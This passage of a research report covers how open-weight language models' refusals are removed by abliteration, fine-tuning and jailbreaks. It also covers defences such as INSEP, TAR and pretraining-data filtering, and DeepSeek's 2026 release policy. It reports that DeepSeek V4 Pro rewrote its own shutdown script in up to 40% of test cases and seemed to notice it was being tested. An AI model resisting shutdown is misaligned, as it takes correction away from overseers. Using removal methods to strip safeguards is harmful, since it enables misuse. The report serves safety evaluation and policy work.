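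| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The new training lowered general-knowledge scores by about one point. Abliterating the protected models lowered the scores of two of them by a further five points or so, so an attacker got a worse model that still refused. This fits the idea that longer refusals tie refusal more closely to the model's other abilities.

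The refusal figures may be somewhat too high, though. About 11% of the protected Llama model's answers were incoherent after the edit, and the LLM judge, which classified answers only as safe or unsafe, could easily have counted some of these as refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tested only one attack, abliteration. They had added the long refusals by fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and more fine-tuning might remove them.

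Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to stop attackers from finding a useful direction at all. They work at the bank JPMorgan Chase. In the earlier toy example, the refusal direction separated harmless instructions, with an average projection of 2, from harmful ones, with an average of 7. INSEP measures this separation as

$$d = \frac{(\text{harmful average} - \text{harmless average})^2}{\text{harmful variance} + \text{harmless variance}}.$$

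The variances measure how widely each group spreads around its average. If both variances are 1 and the averages are 2 and 7, then d = (7 − 2)² / 2 = 12.5. If training moves the averages to 4 and 5, d falls to 0.5 and the two groups overlap heavily. Subtracting one average from the other then reveals much less about what makes the model refuse. Other parts of the training preserve the model's original refusals and ordinary answers, so refusal has to depend on patterns this subtraction doesn't capture.

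Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six older defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary abliteration produced a harm score of 0.80 out of 1 without a defence and 0.05 with INSEP. A popular automated removal tool was the strongest attack on the protected model, but INSEP still cut the tool's harm score from 0.85 to 0.17. The model's general knowledge was unchanged. INSEP also did well on the larger Qwen3-14B.

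Brugere and colleagues ranked the defences by a combined score, which also penalised incoherence, evasion, needless refusals and lost knowledge. Each of the six older defences scored worse than no defence on at least one model. Some looked safe only because they had broken the model. For example, one protected Gemma model gave almost no harmful answers, but it gave a direct answer only 17% of the time.

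INSEP's results need independent testing, especially after what happened to TAR. INSEP's developers designed the benchmark and the combined score, and the attackers' prompts largely overlapped with the ones used to train the defence. They did not test fine-tuning, or an attacker who redesigns the edit for the protected model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that most research on tamper resistance has the opposite gap, testing only fine-tuning even though users can manipulate prompts or a model's internal activity with far fewer resources.

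### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

TAR and the defences against abliteration start with a model that already has the dangerous ability and try to make that ability hard to access. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, and removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of some of them.

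A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. Models trained on the filtered data did about as well on unrelated subjects as the model trained on all of it.

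On the hardest version of the biology test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They resisted fine-tuning on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles, the test that TAR had failed, left their biology scores unchanged. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked much of the tested knowledge, whereas TAR's model had it but didn't show it.

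Training the filtered models on false biology did not add to their protection. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote scientific papers with deliberate errors and mixed them into the training data, but this often raised the models' scores on a multiple-choice biology exam. They suspect that even wrong text about biology helped the models guess the right answers. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original exam, so they had already removed many guessable questions, but exam scores are still an indirect measure of what a model could help someone do.

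#### What it would cost to undo

The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, many more than earlier defences did, but running that many steps is cheap. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. Fully recovering the knowledge would take more fine-tuning and so cost more, but the expense would hardly deter anyone who could afford a laboratory.

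O'Brien and colleagues think attackers may find it harder to get good training data than computing power. The WMDP exam and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and producing dangerous material would take more specialised expertise. How much of this material an attacker would need is unknown.

Training also keeps getting cheaper. The forum essay estimates that its cost falls by a factor of 1.4 a year from better hardware alone, and by about 4.2 if training methods also keep improving at their recent rate. For a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to break in three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 to break now on the slower estimate, or more than $700,000 on the faster one. These figures are rough, and the essay's main uncertainty is how the cost of an attack grows with the size of the model.

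The evidence is mixed on how model size affects filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford, who tested language models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in the larger ones. But according to the forum essay, larger models need fewer examples to learn something and are better at working out missing knowledge from related material. DeepSeek's V4 and other leading Chinese models are far larger than any in these experiments.

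#### A challenge in October 2026

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the missing knowledge had slowed the attacks. Using the original filtered and unfiltered models, they changed how a model's weights represent the same calculation before fine-tuning. The change required little computation and left the model's answers identical, but it affected how quickly the model learned.

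After 293 training steps, the filtered model got 69.3% of its training questions right with the change and 58.5% without it. The unfiltered model got 68.9%. A similar change in the opposite direction slowed the unfiltered model so much that it learned less than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once researchers allow for such changes.

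Their results show, more narrowly, that slow recovery does not by itself prove that a model lacks the knowledge, and that part of the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured may be easy to remove. A model can partly memorise its training questions, so questions held back from training are a better test of recovered knowledge. On those, the unfiltered model scored 60.0%, the changed filtered model 54.0% and the unchanged filtered model 45.3%. The change closed more than half of the gap, but the remaining difference is uncertain because each attack was run only three times. The experiment also stopped long before 10,000 steps.

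### Knowledge in the prompt and skills that cannot be left out

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but a user can still supply information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put a research summary containing the answer before each one, and the filtered models did well. A model with web access could find such passages itself, though a person could also find and read them without the model. The danger is therefore greater when the model can combine or explain material that the user wouldn't understand alone.

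Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied passages, but none of the defences held against attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. Filtering could still slow down someone who lacks the right documents, though this is weaker protection than one might infer from the 10,000-step figure.

Filtering training data is harder for programming. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good general assistant. But code, bug reports and security advice teach a model to repair software as well as attack it, and programming is one of the main things customers want from these models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but still safer than existing post-training safeguards.

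A developer could leave detailed accounts of particular attacks out of the training data, but a strong programming model might work out many of them from what remains. TAR brought scores on WMDP's computer security questions close to chance, but that test measures knowledge of facts, which makes it weak evidence about whether a model can find a flaw in a program it is given. O'Brien and colleagues studied only biology, so their results don't settle whether filtering would work for programming.

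Filtering also seems poor at producing refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as complying with a request can arise from almost any text. If they are right, a developer might use filtering to keep some dangerous virology out of a model, but could not use it to stop the model from writing scam messages.

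### Lasting safety and lasting censorship

None of these methods depends on the subject being dangerous. TAR needs a measure of the behaviour to suppress, and INSEP needs a set of requests that the model should keep refusing, so a developer could use questions about Tiananmen instead of questions about weapons. A long refusal about Taiwan could also include the official position. Nothing in the mathematics rules out using these methods to protect political censorship, but the experiments described above tested protection against helping with harm, so they don't show how well that would work.

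If such protection worked, it would also block repairs like those Perplexity and Microsoft made to R1. They could retrain the model's political answers because its weights were easy to change, which is also why others can remove its harm refusals. Protection would also make a developer's mistakes hard for users to correct, such as the oversensitivity to ordinary biology questions that Qi and colleagues found in one TAR model.

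Filtering, which China's national standard already requires, would affect political knowledge differently from dangerous biology. Removing refusals would not bring back the missing political facts, but they would be much easier to restore. Histories of 1989 are public, and a user can paste one into the prompt or train a model on many of them without hiring experts. But the user has to know what is missing, and someone who has never heard of a dissident won't think to supply his biography.

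A political slant comes from a lot of text, so leaving out a few documents would not reliably create or remove it. Methods that protect refusals might not preserve it either, since a model can give slanted answers without refusing. TAR's general approach could in principle protect any behaviour that a program can score, including a slant, but so far it has protected even refusals of harmful requests poorly.

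A developer could limit lasting safeguards to a few subjects that governments broadly agree on, such as biological weapons. That would avoid most of the conflict, but the developer would still choose the subjects, under the laws of its own country. DeepSeek has said it prefers safety measures that last after release, and Chinese law treats political content and dangerous content as parts of the same duty. To find out which kind of content a safeguard blocks, outsiders would need to test the model on both.

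## 2025 to December 2026: developers and evaluators take removal into account

No known safeguard reliably survives modification, so a developer that plans to publish weights has to decide how much to rely on the model's refusals when it judges the risk. It can test the model as released, which assumes users will leave the refusals in place, or test a copy that no longer refuses. In 2025, DeepSeek and OpenAI each published tests of their own models with some protection removed, but OpenAI removed much more.

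### Two companies test their own models

DeepSeek's paper on R1 appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study*, this made DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 safety questions. With the external controls switched off, R1 gave unsafe answers about twice as often, and DeepSeek rated it "relatively unsafe". Those controls are service-layer filters, so people who ran R1 on their own machines had been using it without them since January.

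DeepSeek also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. They raised the rate of harmful answers from every model in the comparison, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Jailbreaks work on closed models too, but the company running a closed model can add a filter or suspend the user. DeepSeek can't do either for a copy on someone else's computer. It advised developers who build on open models to add similar controls. That advice is sensible for a company with a customer-service bot, but it doesn't stop a user who wants a model without controls.

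Neither switching off a filter nor using a clever prompt changes the weights, so these results describe R1 with its trained-in refusals still in place. OpenAI had gone further in August, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected to the usual practice of counting how often the published model refuses unsafe requests, because a determined attacker would alter the model first. They therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and computer attacks. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch.

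The altered model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the published model had scored zero only because it refused to answer. The altered model beat the human experts' baseline on those questions, but it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The altered model was less capable overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below the "High" danger level in its own safety rules. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests, but did worse on the others and was weaker at computer attacks. Compared with the best open-weight models, it was at most slightly ahead in biology. The extra training barely improved its skill at computer attacks, where the original gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks. OpenAI took these results as a reason to go ahead with the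 release.

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss harmful training but did not do the same to DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, so their comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. This supports their conclusion that the release added little. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped with further tests that provided a partial check. On those tests, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above a version of R1.

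The paper cites R1 1776 as an "uncensored" model of the kind an attacker might make by training away refusals. The example fits poorly because Perplexity's model had lost the political censorship but, in Microsoft's test, fulfilled harmful requests about as often as the original R1.

### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek was less open about the most extreme risks in 2025. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for dangers to public safety and social stability but had not published the results. A year later it paid an outside organisation to do such an evaluation in public.

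Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, tested the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) on 25 November. Concordia designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Concordia compared the model with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and the model's April predecessor.

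In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed model and the best open-weight one. It could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. Concordia also checked its records for ability tests the model had refused. A refusal can look like ignorance, as it did with gpt-oss.

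Concordia then attacked the model with adaptive jailbreaks, which an attacker adjusts as the model responds. The model's scores on a 100-point scale of safe behaviour fell by roughly 40 to 65 points, depending on the area. Service-layer filters, which Concordia and DeepSeek call guardrails, raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. That gain is still smaller than the largest loss, so if Concordia measured the losses with the filters off, the filters can't have fully offset them in every area.

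The results without guardrails apply to anyone who downloads the weights. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, for example, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

The assessment did not examine altered weights. Concordia describes its method as "black-box API testing", which means sending prompts to a running model and reading the replies. This method can't be used to fine-tune or abliterate a model, so "without guardrails" here means DeepSeek's own trained model with the filters off. The jailbreaks give some idea of what the model does when its refusals fail, but an attacker has to get each jailbreak to work, whereas an abliterated copy answers a plain request. AISI, the British government's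 AI Security Institute, makes the general point that testing inputs and outputs can't reveal the risks of a modified model. It recommends giving auditors full access so that they can measure what a model can do after harmful fine-tuning.

FAR.AI, an American research group, had already tested V4 Pro and called its built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

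### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, eight days after Concordia's assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on extreme risks. The company says it will keep publishing weights, but no longer on the same terms for every model. It requires separate approvals for its hosted service and for downloadable weights, so a model approved for its app doesn't automatically qualify for download (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

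The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest available open-weight model and the leading closed models, then assigns the new model to a tier.

| Tier | The model's ability in that domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
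| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis documents a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee approves |

A red line is an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek assigns tiers separately for each domain because a model that trails overall could still lead in one dangerous skill. For L2 models, it also considers releasing in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

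The ethics committee has at least seven members from departments such as management, safety, law and product. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary, so its own staff can make decisions without them. However, the policy requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. Each model card, the document published with a model, must state which risks DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results and give the reasons for the release.

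DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and it hasn't promised to publish the full analysis of safety margins for its most capable models. Outsiders might therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin but not how large it was.

The tiers would not have held back V4 Pro. Concordia found the August version weaker than the best open-weight model in every area it tested, which would put it in L1 in all of them. A model's tier also depends on what rivals publish. If a rival publishes a stronger model while DeepSeek is still deciding about an L2 model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. The least cautious developer could therefore weaken the restrictions on a more cautious one.

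#### Measures that last after release

For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prioritize safety measures that still work after release, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek is clearly acknowledging that a filter on its servers can't protect a downloaded model. But few of the measures in the policy would still work after release.

程 describes three groups of measures: safety built into the model through filtered pretraining data and post-training, guardrails around the hosted service, and, for open weights, model cards, a licence and terms of acceptable use. The guardrails don't apply to downloaded weights. Model cards and terms still do, but they don't physically stop anyone, and DeepSeek's usual MIT licence doesn't restrict use. Users can remove the refusals added in post-training. The remaining measure is filtering pretraining data, which is promising in small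 experiments on biology, but the protection it gives is disputed and untested on models of DeepSeek's size.

### What "without guardrails" leaves in place

Before DeepSeek publishes any weights, it will test the model in all four domains without service-layer guardrails, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) gives the wording as "without service-level safeguards". The policy lists trained-in safety and external guardrails as separate layers, so the test removes the filters on DeepSeek's servers but leaves the model's trained-in refusals in place. Neither report describes a requirement to fine-tune or edit the weights first.

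Abliteration cut DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's refusals from 600 to three in Prime Intellect's tests. Evaluators who only switched off the guardrails would have counted 600.

DeepSeek's tiers may partly avoid this problem because they depend on what a model can do. A model that can attack a network still has that ability when it refuses to. If DeepSeek tests ability with questions the model will answer, or with an internal copy that doesn't refuse, removing the refusals later won't change the tier.

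But the policy also considers a model's inclinations. Its evaluations cover whether a model tends to use a dangerous ability and whether the protections in a given channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. That distinction is fair for a model on DeepSeek's own servers. But the inclination to refuse is one of the easiest things to change in a downloaded model, so it shouldn't count for much in a decision to publish the weights.

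DeepSeek could close most of this gap cheaply by abliterating a copy of each new model and repeating its existing tests on that copy. Abliteration costs almost nothing compared with training the model. The other half of OpenAI's test, training a model to be better at dangerous tasks, takes far more money and expertise. In biology, though, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and letting the model search the web. Testing an abliterated copy would therefore probably have revealed much of the danger.

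### The frameworks behind the policy

DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote as guidance for developers of advanced models. The framework is not much help with the removal of refusals, because many of its procedures rely on the developer's ability to restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it. Developers cannot do any of these once people have downloaded the weights.

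Concordia makes this criticism itself in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document it wrote with Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) in November 2026. They keep the red lines but tell developers of open-weight models to react to warning signs earlier. A closed model can have somewhat more dangerous abilities at the same overall risk because its filters and access rules reduce the danger. An open-weight model has no such protection, and one altered copy can spread to many users.

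The companion also leaves out loss of control, citing no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. DeepSeek's policy includes loss of control for both channels. The Concordia assessment gives some support to DeepSeek's choice, since V4 Pro interfered with its own shutdown more than three times as often without guardrails.

Other Chinese developers have started to use outside testers. Stan reports that Tencent had two safety companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before its release in November 2026. Nothing indicates that they tested a copy with its refusals removed.

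### Should a release be judged as if the refusals were gone?

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should publish the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Its main reason is that nobody can recall a model after its release. It also rejects the argument that open models must be safe because no catastrophe has happened yet, since past models were less capable than the ones now coming out. *Red Lines* (2026), a US national security report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and calls them a serious and growing threat.

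The evidence on removal strengthens this case. Altered copies of popular models appear quickly, anyone can download them, and an attacker needs only one that works. How often the original refuses is therefore a very poor guide to what a determined person can get from the model. Refusals do still stop people who use the original and give up when it refuses, and they prevent some accidental harm, so there is good reason to keep training models to refuse. But the policies discussed here are about attacks that could do great damage, and somebody planning one is unlikely to give up after a refusal.

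A developer can judge a model as if it had no refusals and still publish its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The harder disagreement is over what to compare the altered model with.

#### The eight-month gap

People who favour open release can point out that the strongest open models trail the strongest closed ones, so publishing them adds little to what attackers can already use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier, with performance similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

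CAISI estimated this from a statistical model designed for school exams. Each AI model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are then $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by $3^{2.3}$, or about 12.5. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

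The average hides large differences between subjects, as a selection of CAISI's percentage scores shows.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Expert scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
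| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

V4 Pro solved fewer than half as many hacking challenges as GPT-5.5, though CAISI estimated its score from a subset of them. On science exams, it scored only slightly below GPT-5.5. The argument that V4 Pro adds little risk is therefore better supported for cyberattacks than for biology or chemistry, at least if science exams give some indication of dangerous skill in those fields.

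Sources also disagree about the size of the gap. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with models only about two months old. In December 2025 Stanford HAI judged that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts or even pulled ahead. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them. Its estimate is probably better than DeepSeek's, but it covers only the ability of one version from April. CAISI did not test refusals or altered copies.

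#### Compared with what?

Even if the gap is eight months, the added risk may not be small. A closed model may be more capable, but its owner can filter requests and ban users, so an attacker might get more help from a weaker open model that answers everything. The right comparison is between what an attacker can get from the closed model despite its protections and what they can get from the altered open model.

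To address this in biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. They assumed that attackers could get roughly as much help from the public o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. If so, an open model of similar ability adds little, but it adds more if closed models' protections hold up better than assumed, because attackers then have less help today than the comparison implies. How much it adds can change as companies improve their filters, so an answer from August 2025 may not hold for a model released in 2027.

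Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another problem with comparing a new model only with existing open ones. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 100 points on some scale, and the best open model is at 85. Five releases in a row could each add three points and together reach 100, while each developer could truthfully say that its own release added little. OpenAI's paper therefore recommends considering the absolute level of risk as well. DeepSeek's policy requires its staff to record both what a release adds and how much risk has accumulated, according to 程, though L1 models are still approved based on the comparison alone.

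If open models stay eight months behind, whatever the leading closed models can do now will be available without refusals by the following summer, unless developers hold something back. The delay is valuable only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities and prepare.

#### What modification is good for

The other argument for open release is that being able to alter a model has benefits that worst-case tests don't measure. Perplexity and Microsoft needed R1's weights to make it answer political questions, and Microsoft also used them to make it refuse harmful requests more often. Researchers also need the weights to check what a developer has trained into a model, including by running the worst-case tests that AISI recommends.

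The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that defenders also benefit, because they can adapt a model and run it on their own systems while responding to an attack, without depending on a few closed providers. Hugging Face did roughly this with an open Chinese model in July 2026, when a commercial model refused to help. In its policy, DeepSeek weighs such benefits against the danger of misuse. The Chinese government has so far supported openness too. Webster notes that Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing in July 2026.

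These benefits don't all require the most dangerous models to be open. A model can be frank about Tiananmen without being able to hack a power station, and an L1 model would do for most political questions. But people usually want the best model available. If DeepSeek keeps an L3 model on its own servers, foreign users will get it only with DeepSeek's filters and political training, and nobody will be able to make an uncensored version like R1 1776. A rule meant to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would then also protect the censorship in DeepSeek's strongest models.
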